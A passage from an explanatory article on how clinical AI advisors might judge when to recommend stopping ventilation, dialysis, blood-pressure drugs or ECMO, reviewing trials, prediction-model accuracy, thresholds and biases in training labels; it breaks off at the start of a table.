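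Trials of breathing support after extubation give some evidence on whether reintubation itself causes deaths. To prevent reintubation, some patients get pressure through a mask or warm oxygen at high flow through the nose. Burns and colleagues describe an analysis of 36 trials with 6,806 patients, which found that both treatments probably reduce reintubation but neither reduced short-term deaths. If reintubation caused most of the extra deaths among reintubated patients, preventing it should save some lives. However, the support prevented only about four or five reintubations per 100 patients, so the trials could have missed a small effect on deaths.

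A developer who attributed the whole eight- to tenfold increase to premature removal would therefore overestimate its harm and set too strict a threshold. The software would then keep patients on ventilators to avoid deaths that waiting would not prevent.

### What an unneeded day costs

Extra time on a ventilator weakens the breathing muscles and can injure the airway. According to Burns and colleagues, the risk of pneumonia rises steeply after the fifth day, and weaning takes up roughly 40% of the time patients spend on ventilators. Patients who stay on longer were already sicker, so here too the raw association between ventilator time and death overstates the harm.

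Randomised trials show that much of this time is avoidable. In one study of 300 patients, daily screening followed by a breathing trial cut the median time on the ventilator from 6 days to 4.5. In another study of 336 patients, adding a daily pause in sedation to the daily breathing trial saved a further 3.1 days.

Doctors also underestimate patients' readiness to come off the ventilator. *The PROMIZING trial enrollment algorithm for early identification of patients* describes a series of checks for patients whose doctors expected them to need at least 24 more hours of ventilation. A quarter of these patients passed every check and came off safely.

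Some patients pull out their breathing tube before anyone has decided they are ready. *Characteristics and outcomes of unplanned extubation in adult ICU* (Alreyes, Alobaid and colleagues, 2026) reports 226 unplanned extubations among 4,054 patients on ventilators in a Saudi hospital. Patients removed the tube themselves in 77% of these cases, and the rest were accidents.

Many patients whose breathing tube comes out before staff planned to remove it do not need it put back. NEJM Journal Watch, a digest of medical research, summarises a French study in which about 60% of more than 700 patients who removed their own tube did not need it back within 48 hours. *Analysis of the current status of "pseudo" unplanned endotracheal extubation* found a lower share in China, where 44 to 47% of all unplanned extubations needed no reintubation within 24 hours. AACN's *Nurse-led Initiative Reduces Unplanned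 Extubations* describes a unit with a higher share, where 76% of 343 unplanned extubations needed no reintubation.

This doesn't mean that half of all patients on ventilators could come off today. A patient who is awake and strong enough to pull out a tube is often well on the way to recovery. In *Risk factors and outcomes after unplanned extubations on the ICU*, 19% of 74 such patients died in hospital, compared with 32% of 296 other patients on ventilators. Losing the tube is unlikely to have caused the lower death rate. Self-extubation is also dangerous because nobody has prepared for it. Of those patients who needed the tube back, 89% needed it within an hour.

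Still, these cases are one of the few ways to see needless continuation, which hospital records mostly hide.

Testing earlier or more often is not always better. In one study that Burns and colleagues cite, more patients had to be reintubated when doctors screened them at an earlier stage and then used a very easy breathing trial. In another, screening more than once a day lengthened the time to successful extubation when staff used the easier kind of breathing trial. An advisor that monitors patients continuously could therefore prompt too many tests, and developers should check whether it does before hospitals rely on it.

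### What the models can predict

Sterr, Reintke and colleagues (2024), in *Predictors of weaning failure in ventilated intensive care patients*, counted 145 predictors, including nine machine-learning models, in 140 studies. The most studied predictor is the rapid shallow breathing index, which is breaths per minute divided by litres per breath. It rises when a tired patient takes quick, small breaths. A patient taking 30 breaths a minute of 0.3 litres each scores 100, just under the usual limit of 105. Across 48 studies, the index had a sensitivity of 83% for success and a specificity of 58%, so it cleared 42% of the patients who went on to fail weaning.

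Chen and colleagues combined 12 routine measurements using LightGBM, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. In a separate test group of patients who had passed a breathing trial, the model had an AUROC of 0.861, compared with 0.637 for the breathing index. The model's sensitivity was 0.800, its specificity 0.763, its positive predictive value 0.977 and its negative predictive value 0.231.

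In 1,000 similar patients, those figures work out roughly as follows.

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice: remove the tube | 742 | 17 | 759 |
| Advice: keep the tube | 185 | 56 | 241 |
| Total | 927 | 73 | 1,000 |

Removing every tube would be right for 92.7% of these patients, so the model's positive predictive value of 97.7% is an improvement of only five percentage points. The model does separate patients by risk. About 2% of those it clears for tube removal would fail, compared with 23% of those it advises keeping on the tube. Its advice to keep the tube is therefore wrong about three times in four. Failure here includes patients who needed only mask ventilation.

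These results depend on a threshold of 0.85. At 0.65, the sensitivity rises to 0.987 and the negative predictive value to 0.725. The table below compares both settings with extubating everyone who passes the breathing trial.

| Policy for 1,000 patients | Kept on the ventilator needlessly | Extubated and then fail |
|---|---|---|
| Extubate everyone | 0 | 73 |
| Threshold of 0.65 | 12 | 41 |
| Threshold of 0.85 | 185 | 17 |

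Moving from the lower threshold to the higher one avoids 24 failed extubations but adds 173 needless waits, so it is worthwhile only if a failed extubation is more than seven times as bad as a needless wait. This comparison assumes that waiting prevents the failure, but waiting may only postpone it.

The model's screen display instead labels any score of 50% or more as a high probability of success. In Chen and colleagues' example, a patient whose score rises to 72.5% gets this label. Either of the paper's two thresholds could apply to him, and he would meet the 65% threshold but not the 85% one. The score probably doesn't match a patient's actual chance of success, because failures were rare and the developers added artificial ones to the training data. This tends to make success look less likely than it is. A hospital would need to recalibrate the model on its own patients before showing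 doctors a percentage.

Better data might help more than a better algorithm. The records at Chen's hospital had no usable measure of cough strength, so the model relied partly on leg strength. Its second most influential input was the department that admitted the patient, which may mean something different in another hospital.

Written notes may contain information about a patient's cough. In *Enhancing Extubation Failure Prediction with LLM-Derived Features from Respiratory Therapy Clinical Notes*, Chaiken, Khowal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search respiratory therapists' notes for details such as cough strength and the amount of phlegm, then added these details to a standard statistical model. They studied 3,243 patients who had spent at least 24 hours on a ventilator. Of these patients, 20% needed the tube again or died within a week.

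The notes raised the AUROC from 0.733 to 0.752, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Chaiken and colleagues estimate that using the notes would prevent about five false alarms per 100 patients if the aim were to miss failures in no more than 5% of patients. But therapists had recorded whether the cough was strong or weak for only 11% of patients. A newer language model might read the notes more accurately, but it couldn't recover the missing observations.

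The hospital already used a checklist of 19 yes-or-no questions, which had a sensitivity and a specificity of 55%, only slightly better than chance. Of 81 patients who failed after a checklist assessment, the checklist had marked 40 as high risk, while the new model marked 59. This comparison is slightly biased against the checklist, because patients it marked as high risk received extra care, which may have prevented some of the failures it predicted.

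The choice of patients also affects how accurate a model appears. When Chaiken and colleagues included people who had spent as little as one hour on a ventilator, the AUROC rose to 0.796. Many such patients are recovering from surgery. They are easy to classify, and doctors seldom need help with them. So we can't tell from Chen's 0.861 and Chaiken's 0.752 which model is better. Chaiken and colleagues also left out patients with an order against reintubation or resuscitation, which helps keep withdrawals of life support out of the data.

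### Software that adjusts the ventilator

Ventilator software can affect how soon a patient breathes unaided, even if it never advises extubation. Two recent trials tested such software, one in adults and one in children.

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* reports the adult trial, ACTiVE, which found no gain in days alive and off the ventilator with automated ventilation. According to *ACTiVE*, The Bottom Line's review of the trial, the automated ventilator lowered its support as the patient breathed more. It could also run a breathing trial of about 30 minutes and end it if the patient struggled. Doctors still decided when to take out the tube, and in both groups staff checked at least three times a day whether the patient was ready.

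Survivors spent a median of 3.3 days on the ventilator with the automated mode and 2.6 days without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Extubation failed about equally often in both groups. Severe low oxygen was less common with automation (16% against 21%), but this could also be due to chance, because the researchers compared many outcomes. The most likely explanation for the overall result is that the conventional group received very good care, so there was little delay for the software to reduce. Automation might help more in hospitals with fewer trained staff, as The Bottom Line suggests.

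The trial in children had a more encouraging result. RT, a trade magazine for respiratory care, reports that the trial included 248 children with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The software recommended settings meant to protect the lungs and keep the breathing muscles from wasting away. Median weaning time was 0.09 days (about two hours) with the software and 1.04 days under usual care. DecenTrialz's copy of the trial's registration, *Real-time Effort Driven VENTilator Management*, lists weaning time as the main outcome.

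Children in the software group also seemed to have stronger breathing muscles at their first breathing trial, though the two groups were similar when they left hospital. The faster weaning could therefore have come from settings that preserved muscle strength rather than from better judgement about when to extubate. Medical Dialogues' *Pediatric ARDS Study Shows Early Weaning Benefit With Lung-Diaphragm Protective Ventilation* notes that the study took place at only one centre, where staff used the software with a pressure probe in the gullet. Another hospital might not get the same benefit from the software alone.

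### Software that advises on extubation

Few trials have tested whether a prediction improves the decision, and the early results are discouraging. In a 2006 trial that Burns and colleagues describe, staff measured the rapid shallow breathing index in 304 patients but used it in the decision to wean for only 153. The index made the criteria for weaning stricter, so those 153 took longer to wean, but extubation failed just as often as in the others.

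A later trial tested the ExPreS score, which combines several measurements, in 540 patients. Reintubation fell among patients whose doctors followed the protocol, but not when the researchers compared all patients by the group they were randomly assigned to. The second comparison is more reliable because patients whose doctors follow a protocol may differ from those whose doctors don't.

Extubation Advisor, a newer tool, measures how much the time between breaths varies during a breathing trial, because breathing tends to become more regular under strain. In *Liberation from mechanical ventilation using Extubation Advisor Decision Support (LEADS)*, Burns, Allan and colleagues (2025) report that its score had an AUROC of 0.69 in an earlier study of 721 patients, compared with 0.61 for the rapid shallow breathing index. The tool's report combines the score with a checklist and suggestions for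 lowering the patient's risk, and doctors may use it as they see fit.

The LEADS pilot trial planned to enrol 100 patients at ten Canadian hospitals. It was designed to test whether a larger trial is practical, for example whether hospitals can recruit enough patients and deliver the reports on time, so it is too small to show whether patients benefit. The University of Ottawa's *Turning ICU monitoring data into decision support for ventilation care* reports that the pilot is complete and that its leaders have applied for funding for a 700-patient trial. Tundra Space's April 2026 copy of the registry entry, *Liberation From Mechanical Ventilation Using Extubation Advisor Decision Support*, lists 200 patients and a completion date of 31 December 2026.

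Health Canada has approved Extubation Advisor, and The Ottawa Hospital is using it in intensive care for a year. Andrew Seely, who invented the tool and co-leads the trial, also founded the company that sells it. That is common for medical devices, but it makes the larger trial more important, because Health Canada approved the tool before anyone had shown that it helps patients.

Decision support in intensive care has a similar record overall. *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care* (Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo and Ruiz-Cacho, 2026) covers ten randomised trials with about 100,000 patients. In eight, the tools improved some part of the care process, such as how early staff noticed that a patient was getting worse, but only two trials reported fewer deaths. Those two tested a model that predicts sepsis and an early-warning system, both of which drew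 attention to patients who might need more treatment, not less.

### What a passed breathing trial leaves to predict

By the time a patient has passed a breathing trial and the doctor wants to remove the tube, the doctor already has most of the useful information. A model can then change the decision only by advising against removal. Its training data also include only patients whose doctors removed the tube, so they provide no evidence about patients who passed the trial but kept it. Some of those patients may have been the clearest cases of unnecessary ventilation.

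An AI advisor can help more before the breathing trial, when a patient may be ready and nobody has tested him. A wrong prompt does little harm, because staff can end the trial within minutes and turn the ventilator back up. Chen and colleagues report that a dashboard at their hospital shortened intubation by about 21 hours. It showed staff the predictions of two earlier models, one for when patients could start weaning and one for when they could breathe alone. Only a randomised trial could separate the dashboard's effect from other changes in care. Even so, an advisor can reasonably suggest a first breathing trial at a much lower probability of success than it would need to recommend extubation.

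Once a patient passes a breathing trial, the advisor should normally support extubation. It should advise waiting only if the patient's risk of failed extubation is well above average and the wait has a purpose, such as letting sedatives wear off, removing excess fluid or clearing phlegm. If nothing is likely to improve by tomorrow, another day on the ventilator mainly adds to the risk of pneumonia and muscle weakness.

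A high risk score can also be a reason to prepare for breathing problems while still taking out the tube. According to the review by Burns and colleagues, preventive breathing support stops one reintubation for every 60 patients treated if their risk is 5%, and one for every 11 if their risk is 40%. It helps only if staff start it before the patient has trouble breathing. Staff could use a model that reliably separates low from high risk to decide who should have it, even if most of the high-risk patients would have managed without it.

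The man with pneumonia has passed his breathing trial, but his 9% chance of failing is above the 7% limit for removing the tube in the earlier example, so the advice is to wait. In the pooled trials, high-flow oxygen cut the odds of reintubation by 37%. If it worked as well for him, his risk would fall to about 6%, and the advice would change to removing the tube today and starting the oxygen at once.

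## When should it advise stopping dialysis?

If the kidneys may recover, trying to stop dialysis is fairly low-risk, because stopping too early usually does harm slowly enough for staff to notice and restart treatment. But stopping normally ends in death if the kidneys have failed for good.

In 2012, KDIGO, the international body that writes kidney guidelines, advised doctors to stop dialysis when the kidneys have recovered enough or when it is "no longer consistent with the goals of care", as quoted in NephJC's *Dialyze Less, Recover More* (2025). Stopping because the kidneys have recovered is called liberation, and stopping because dialysis no longer fits the goals of care is called withdrawal. KDIGO's *Acute Kidney Injury* describes a 2026 draft, the first major update since 2012, which also revises the guidance on stopping.

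Two more invented patients show the difference. A woman of 59 lost her kidney function during a severe infection and has had dialysis for nine days. She is now off the ventilator and passing some urine. A man of 78 has had dialysis three times a week for six years, and this morning he told a nurse that he'd had enough.

### Dialysis only when something triggers it

The woman has acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that may reverse. Many hospitals, especially in North America, give stable patients like her dialysis three times a week, a schedule borrowed from the treatment of long-term kidney failure, according to *Kidney health during critical illness or upon major surgery* (Saritas, Cantaluppi and colleagues, 2026).

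*A Conservative Dialysis Strategy and Kidney Function Recovery* (Liu, Siew and Tuot, 2025) reports a trial, LIBERATE-D, that tested that routine in 220 adults at four US centres. They had started dialysis a median of nine days earlier, and their doctors expected them to need it after leaving hospital. Half had three sessions a week until they passed enough urine, or their kidneys cleared enough waste, to try stopping. The other half had dialysis only when they met one of the triggers below, which come from The Bottom Line's *LIBERATE-D*.

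| Problem | Trigger for dialysis |
|---|---|
| Waste in the blood | Urea nitrogen above 112 mg/dL |
| High potassium, which can stop the heart | Above 6.0 mEq/L, or above 5.5 despite drugs |
| Acid in the blood | Despite drugs, pH below 7.15, or below 7.25 with bicarbonate under 14 mEq/L |
| Fluid on the lungs | Needing more than 5 litres of oxygen a minute, or more than 50% oxygen through a tube in the neck |
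| Anything else | The clinician's judgement, with the reason recorded |

NephJC gives the second acid limit differently, as a bicarbonate below 12 at any pH, so a developer should copy the triggers from the trial's own protocol.

By discharge, 70 of 109 patients in the trigger group (64.2%) had recovered, compared with 55 of 109 in the scheduled group (50.5%). Recovery meant being alive and off dialysis for at least 14 days in a row. The difference was barely statistically significant, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 26.8 percentage points. After a planned adjustment for age, sex, race, ethnicity and earlier kidney function, the odds ratio fell from 1.76 to 1.56 and was no longer significant.

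The main benefit may be faster recovery. In the first 28 days, the trigger group had a median of 21 consecutive days without dialysis and the scheduled group had 5, but recovery rates had converged by day 90. The definition of recovery may also have favoured the trigger group. A patient with middling kidney function would count as recovered if no trigger occurred, while an identical patient in the scheduled group would stay on dialysis until her urine met the limits.

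Even so, the trial found that dialysis was often continued needlessly. About a third of the trigger group had no dialysis after joining the trial, although their doctors had expected all of them to go home on it.

The safety results are mixed. Blood pressure fell during dialysis less often in the trigger group (69 events against 97), and serious complications were about equally common in both groups. By day 28, 14 patients in the trigger group had died, compared with 7 in the scheduled group. By day 90, however, the trigger group had the lower death rate, at 14.7% against 18.5%. Both differences could be due to chance. The plausible range at day 90 runs from 13.7 percentage points fewer deaths with triggers to 6.1 more, so the trial can't rule out that waiting for a trigger increases deaths.

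The study also provides no evidence about unstable patients, because the researchers excluded anyone who was on a ventilator, needed continuous blood-pressure drugs or required a lot of oxygen. Of the 909 people they assessed, nearly 400 did not take part because their clinical team declined. The 59-year-old woman would have qualified last week only if she had already been off the ventilator.

### Is continuing the safe default?

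LIBERATE-D casts doubt on the assumption that an extra dialysis session does no harm. That assumption, together with the concern that a missed session might do harm, makes three sessions a week look safe. Saritas and colleagues call each session "a non-neutral act" because dialysis can lower blood pressure and inflame tissue while the kidney is healing.

In *What is the best dialysis regimen for severe AKI*, Chou, Ng and colleagues (2026) cite a scanning study of patients on long-term dialysis, in which blood flow to the kidneys fell by about 18% during a standard session. In acute injury, they find little direct evidence that falls in blood pressure prevent recovery, because the sickest patients tend to have both more falls and worse kidneys. Better evidence comes from STARRT-AKI, a large randomised trial of when to start dialysis. Starting early did not reduce deaths, and it left more patients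 on dialysis at 90 days.

There is a limit to this. Saritas and colleagues point to another trial, AKIKI-2, in which waiting too long to start was dangerous.

For dialysis, H (the harm of unneeded support) in the earlier arithmetic may include a longer wait before the kidneys work again. L (the loss from going without needed support) is modest for a stable patient if staff will catch the problem and restart dialysis in time. If L and H were equal, the threshold would be 50%, and an advisor should suggest a trial without dialysis whenever the patient probably no longer needs it. That threshold is much more permissive than the 10% used for the breathing tube.

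But L stays modest only while somebody is monitoring the patient. NephJC notes that three fixed sessions a week take less staff work than triggers, which require daily examination and blood tests. Software could help by comparing every new result with the restart limits. Advice to stop should include those limits, the time of the next blood test and the name of the person who will read it, because stopping without them is riskier.

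An advisor would also need the patient's weight, fluid balance and breathing, because blood tests alone could miss that she was retaining fluid. In the trigger group, clinicians' judgement prompted 46% of dialysis sessions, mostly because of fluid or symptoms of waste build-up. Urea prompted 36%, potassium 13% and low oxygen 8%.

Once she goes home, the checks become less frequent. Healio (2025) summarises American guidance to taper dialysis as urine output rises and to track recovery with blood tests and timed urine collections. An advisor built for hospital patients shouldn't use the same threshold in a clinic that sees patients once a week.

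### Predicting whether a stop will last

Doctors mostly decide when to stop dialysis by how much urine the patient makes. In *Discrepancies between declared and real practices of continuous renal replacement therapy*, 93% of 243 French intensive care doctors named urine output as their main criterion for stopping continuous dialysis, which runs day and night, and only 3% used a protocol. Their stated minimum averaged 612 mL a day, but the real patients whose records the researchers examined made markedly less. According to Chou and colleagues, patients who make more than 400 mL a day without diuretics (drugs that increase urine), or more than 2,300 mL with them, have a better than 80% chance of stopping continuous dialysis successfully.

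Researchers have built several models to improve on this. EMJ's *Study Identifies Key Predictors of Successful RRT Weaning in AKI* describes one, UNDERSCORE, based on 554 patients from two trials. Doctors tried stopping dialysis in only 180 of them and succeeded in 101. The model's area under the curve was 0.86 in these patients but 0.73 in 415 patients from a Swiss hospital group, where 81% of attempts succeeded. The Swiss doctors were evidently either trying to stop dialysis in different kinds of patients or restarting it less readily.

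UNDERSCORE uses the length of dialysis, the patient's earlier creatinine (a waste product that healthy kidneys remove) and whether she arrived in septic shock. Its other three inputs are urine output, ventilator use and blood-pressure drugs *after* dialysis stops, so a doctor can't use it to decide when to stop. It can help the doctor decide how closely to watch the patient afterwards. A much larger check, in 5,976 patients in the Paris public hospitals, is registered as AP-HP's *Predictive Score for the Success of Discontinuation of Renal Replacement Therapy*. The registration lists the study as completed but gives no results.

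A Korean model predicts whether a patient can successfully stop dialysis using only urine output, urea, potassium and blood pressure, which doctors have measured by the day they stop. *Validation of prediction model for successful discontinuation of continuous renal replacement therapy* (2024) tested it in 1,517 patients and found an AUROC of 0.74. About 17% of patients with low scores stopped successfully, compared with about 70% of those with high scores. In the four patient groups where kidney specialists ran the dialysis, the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.75. In the fifth group, where the attending doctors mostly ran it, the AUROC was 0.56, barely better than chance.

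That result should worry anyone who plans to buy such a model. Restarting dialysis is a doctor's decision, so a model of "successful stopping" partly predicts how the local doctors behave. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this about their own model, built at one hospital in Shanghai, in *Prediction model for successful liberation from continuous renal replacement therapy*. Their doctors could restart dialysis at a potassium of 6.0 if other treatment had failed. The emergency limits in the *Position Statement of the Brazilian Society of Nephrology* are higher, at 6.5 if drugs fail. A patient whose potassium stays at 6.2 despite treatment might therefore count as a failure in Shanghai but as a success at a hospital that uses the higher limit, even if their kidneys work equally well in both places.

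The Shanghai model is simple enough to calculate by hand. The chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−x), where

x = −2.620 − 0.171 × organ-failure score + 0.107 × urine (in hundreds of mL a day) + 0.039 × percentage fall in creatinine + 0.050 × mean blood pressure

The formula subtracts a further 0.669 if sepsis caused the kidney injury and 0.965 if the patient is on drugs that support the circulation. Hu and colleagues give the example of a patient with an organ-failure score of 8, 1,400 mL of urine, a 25% fall in creatinine, a blood pressure of 78 and neither sepsis nor such drugs. For this patient, x is 2.385 and the chance of success is 91.6%. If the same patient had 400 mL of urine and were on one of those drugs, the chance would be about 59%.

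In 143 later patients, the model's AUROC was 0.853. It cleared 83 of them to stop dialysis, of whom 19 had to restart or died within a week. It would have kept the other 60 on dialysis, though 12 of them managed without it. But a model using only urine and creatinine reached 0.803, and the difference could be due to chance.

The cut-off was a 52.9% chance of success. Hu and colleagues chose it because it gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity in the original patients, without weighing harms. By the earlier formula, it implies that a failed stop is about 1.1 times as bad as needless dialysis. That ratio might suit a stable patient with daily blood tests. But many of the Shanghai patients were sicker than anyone in LIBERATE-D, and 63% were on drugs to support their circulation the day before stopping, so a hospital would want to choose its own ratio.

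### Death and the definition of success

Hu and colleagues studied 447 patients. A week after stopping dialysis, 241 were alive and off it, 190 had restarted and 16 had died without restarting. The success rate depends on how the researchers count the deaths and how long they wait before judging the outcome.

| Definition of success | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Alive and off dialysis after 7 days | 53.9% |
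| Alive and off dialysis after 72 hours | 60.0% |
| No restart within 7 days, deaths included as successes | 57.5% |
| No restart within 7 days, the 16 deaths left out | 55.9% |

With the shorter wait, 27 failures count as successes. The model also looks better, with an AUROC of 0.891 instead of 0.853, although the patients and the formula are the same.

Death is a competing outcome, because a patient who dies on day three can't restart dialysis on day five. If success means only "no restart", this patient counts as a success. *A Scoring Model with Simple Clinical Parameters to Predict Successful Discontinuation* (2021), which introduced the Korean model, avoided this by leaving out everyone who died within seven days. But a doctor deciding whether to stop dialysis can't leave these patients out, because the doctor doesn't know in advance who they are.

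Withdrawing life support makes the problem worse. Suppose a unit stops dialysis in 100 patients, 20 of whom are dying and whose families have agreed to comfort care. None of the 20 restarts dialysis. A model trained on restarts alone would learn from them that failing organs and very low blood pressure predict a successful stop, and could then recommend stopping dialysis in a similar patient who wanted every treatment. Hu and colleagues reduce this risk by counting death as failure. This is safer, but it groups patients who needed dialysis with patients who died of something else. A developer would do better to predict restart and death separately, and to mark every withdrawal in the training data.

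The models also have little evidence about patients for whom nobody tried stopping dialysis. *Proenkephalin A for assessing kidney integrity and guiding KRT liberation decisions* included 57 such patients out of 181. Some were surely too ill to stop, but LIBERATE-D suggests that others may have been ready.

The advisor doesn't need a very accurate model for the 59-year-old woman. She is stable, her urine output is increasing and staff can test her blood every day. If she meets none of the triggers, the advisor should suggest skipping her next session and checking again tomorrow.

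### When stopping will end in death

The 78-year-old man is on long-term dialysis, so no score for acute kidney injury applies to him. LIBERATE-D and the studies behind the Korean and Shanghai models all excluded patients like him. An advisor should recognise this and decline to give him a score, as it should for any patient unlike those in its training data.

If he stops, he will probably die within about a week, as most of So and Li's patients did. The decision should depend on whether life on dialysis is still worth it to him, and if he can decide, the choice is his.

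The advisor may still be able to correct a mistaken label of permanent kidney failure. *Safety Net kidney after liver transplantation* describes a patient whose kidneys recovered after more than ten months on maintenance dialysis. One case doesn't show how often this happens, and recovery after six years on dialysis is very unlikely. But if a patient started dialysis eight months ago after an acute illness and still passes urine, the advisor should ask for a timed urine collection before anyone assumes that stopping dialysis means death.

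An AI advisor should respond differently to a patient's request to stop dialysis than to a poor prognosis. If a model predicts a high chance that the patient will die this year, his doctor has a reason to ask what he wants from his remaining time. Neither that prediction nor a prediction of what he would prefer is grounds for stopping dialysis. Avoiding the conversation is also harmful, because dialysis patients often get intensive treatment before they die, regardless of what they value.

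He has said that he's had enough, but that may be because an infection, uncontrolled pain or a new drug is making him feel dreadful, and dealing with the cause might change his mind within days. The advisor can search his record for recent changes and ask whether a doctor has examined him since he said it.

Depression is hard to spot in patients with kidney failure because both conditions commonly cause tiredness, poor sleep and loss of appetite. The advisor should ask whether someone qualified has talked to the patient, rather than diagnose depression from the notes. It should also ask whether the patient would accept treatment and wait to see if it helps. Depression doesn't by itself make a patient unable to decide, so it is a reason to offer help, not to overrule them.

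His capacity to decide needs a separate check. He must be able to understand that he will die without dialysis, weigh that against continuing it, and express a choice. The Brazilian statement lists reduced consciousness and brain dysfunction among the complications of waste build-up, so a man who has missed several sessions may be thinking less clearly. If he agrees, one more session could help him think more clearly before he decides.

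He may also mean that he can't stand dialysis as he has it now. Chou and colleagues list cramps, nausea, headaches and exhaustion after sessions, and link them to the strain dialysis puts on the circulation. Removing fluid more slowly might ease them, and peritoneal dialysis avoids abrupt fluid shifts. His doctors could offer to change his schedule for two weeks and agree with him beforehand what would make it worth continuing. He can refuse that too. The advisor should list these checks as questions for his doctors, and it shouldn't keep adding new ones until he gives up asking.

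If he does stop, the restart triggers no longer apply. A potassium of 6.2 is a reason to restart dialysis in the woman of 59, but in him it is an expected part of dying, and an alert telling the night doctor to arrange urgent dialysis would be wrong. Dialysis should restart only if he changes his mind. Because he may become confused as waste builds up, his doctors should ask him while he can still think clearly what they should do if he later asks for dialysis, and record his answer where the software and the night staff will find it.

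## When should it advise stopping drugs or heart and lung equipment?

An advisor can suggest stopping a treatment fairly readily if any problems would appear within hours and staff could restart it immediately. Blood-pressure drugs usually meet both conditions. A heart-lung machine meets them only while its tubes are still in the patient. After a patient stops heart-failure tablets, problems may take months to develop and may cause no symptoms.

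### Blood-pressure drugs

In septic shock, an infection makes blood pressure collapse. Patients usually get norepinephrine first, and some also get vasopressin. As they recover, staff lower the doses in steps, usually aiming to keep mean arterial pressure (the average over a heartbeat) at 65 mmHg or more. *Hemodynamic effects of adjunct arginine vasopressin to norepinephrine in septic shock* notes that pressure typically falls within one to two hours of stopping a drug, if it falls at all. An advisor can therefore recommend one step, wait two hours and use the readings to decide on the next.

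The evidence conflicts on which drug to stop first. *Incidence of hypotension according to the discontinuation order of vasopressors* (Jeon, Song and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial in Seoul of patients on both norepinephrine and vasopressin. Their blood pressure had been steady for at least two hours on fixed doses of both drugs. Staff then lowered the dose of one drug every hour until it was off, and did the same with the other. Blood pressure fell too low within an hour of lowering the first drug in 68% of patients whose norepinephrine was lowered first and 23% of those whose vasopressin was lowered first. Because of this difference, the researchers stopped the trial early, after 78 of a planned 134 patients.

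Over the whole weaning period, however, 76% and 73% of the two groups had low blood pressure. Among vasopressin-first patients whose norepinephrine was later reduced, 65% had low blood pressure at that stage too. The order in which the drugs were reduced seems to have affected when blood pressure fell more than whether it fell. More patients in the vasopressin-first group died in hospital (58% against 34%), but more of them were on ventilators at the start, and deaths by day 28 did not clearly differ.

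Most observational studies suggest the opposite. *Association Between Vasopressor Discontinuation Sequence and Clinical Outcomes in Septic Shock* (Jin, Wu and Wang, 2026) describes a pooled analysis of 957 patients, in which 61% developed low blood pressure when vasopressin was stopped first, compared with 43% when norepinephrine was stopped first. Newer work, including *Strategies for discontinuing vasopressin and norepinephrine during the recovery phase of shock*, found no clear difference after adjusting for how ill the patients were. Among Jin, Wu and Wang's own 187 patients, 35% died within 28 days when vasopressin was stopped first and 31% when norepinephrine was, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

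The starting doses may explain part of the conflict. Jeon's patients all began weaning on 0.3 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. In Jin's study, patients who stopped norepinephrine first were on a median of 0.03, compared with 0.10 for those who stopped vasopressin first. Observational studies may therefore be comparing patients who were almost off norepinephrine with patients who lost vasopressin while they still needed more support.

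The definition of failure can mislead a model too. Suppose two patients deteriorate and both get more norepinephrine. The record shows an increased dose if the drug was still running and a restart if it had been stopped. Counting only restarts would therefore make one order of stopping the drugs look much worse than the other. When Jin and colleagues counted any extra norepinephrine, 53% of the norepinephrine-first group and 56% of the vasopressin-first group had needed it.

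On this evidence, an advisor has no good reason to insist on either order. It should suggest lowering one drug at a time and state the blood pressure at which staff should reverse the step. Careless weaning is unsafe even when staff can restart the drug, because even a short fall in blood pressure can injure organs.

### The evidence for starting is stronger than for stopping

Research on AI advice to start these drugs is much further along. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions earn the most reward. The software learned to decide each hour whether to add vasopressin to norepinephrine. The reward depended on survival, blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a blood marker of shock. The researchers trained the software on the records of 3,608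 patients in California and tested its rule on those of 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals.

The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of those patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started the drug at a lower norepinephrine dose. The odds of death were 19% lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule, after adjustment for other differences. But the benefit was not statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or weighted the parts of the reward equally.

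Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, give further reasons for caution. In randomised trials, vasopressin and similar drugs reduced deaths by about 5%, with a plausible range from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase. The larger benefit in the records may come from an unrecorded factor, such as how soon patients got the right antibiotic. The reward is also questionable. The software lost 20 points for a death and gained 1 for a fall in norepinephrine dose, so many small gains could outweigh a death. Since vasopressin usually allows staff to lower norepinephrine, the reward could favour adding vasopressin even if survival doesn't improve.

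Nobody has tested the rule prospectively on patients, but it has had a large external check, and there are randomised trials of the drug itself. Kalimouttou and colleagues say their rule doesn't cover weaning. Jeon's trial compared only two orders of weaning and had far too few patients to show which order leads to fewer deaths.

*Norepinephrine weaning in septic shock patients by closed loop control* (Merouani, Guignard and colleagues, 2008) describes an older system that did address weaning. It used fuzzy logic, which works with graded categories such as "slightly low" instead of a single cut-off. According to the review *Closed-Loop Pharmacologic Control of Blood Pressure*, patients needed much less norepinephrine during weaning and came off it sooner. But this system adjusted the dose itself, so its results don't show what happens when software advises and a doctor decides.

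When to stop a drug is also harder to learn from records than when to start one. *Towards actionable hypotension prediction* (2025) treats the start of a blood-pressure drug as a useful event to predict, because it usually means a doctor thought the patient needed more help. A stop could mean recovery, a switch to another drug or withdrawal of life support. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* found that, among patients who later died, doctors' use of these drugs dropped rapidly in the last ten hours while the software kept recommending them. Many of those stops were probably withdrawals, so developers need to mark them in the training data, as with dialysis.

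### Turning down a heart-lung machine

Staff test whether a patient can come off veno-arterial ECMO by turning down its blood flow while the tubes are still in. The patient's heart must then pump more of the blood. Staff watch the blood pressure and use ultrasound to see how well the heart pumps, and they turn the flow back up if the heart can't pump enough.

Hospitals run this test in very different ways. The first row below comes from *Predictors of weaning failure in case of VA ECMO implantation*, and the other two come from studies listed in the review *Parameters associated with successful weaning of veno-arterial extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*.

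| Patients | Test | Definition of success after removal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
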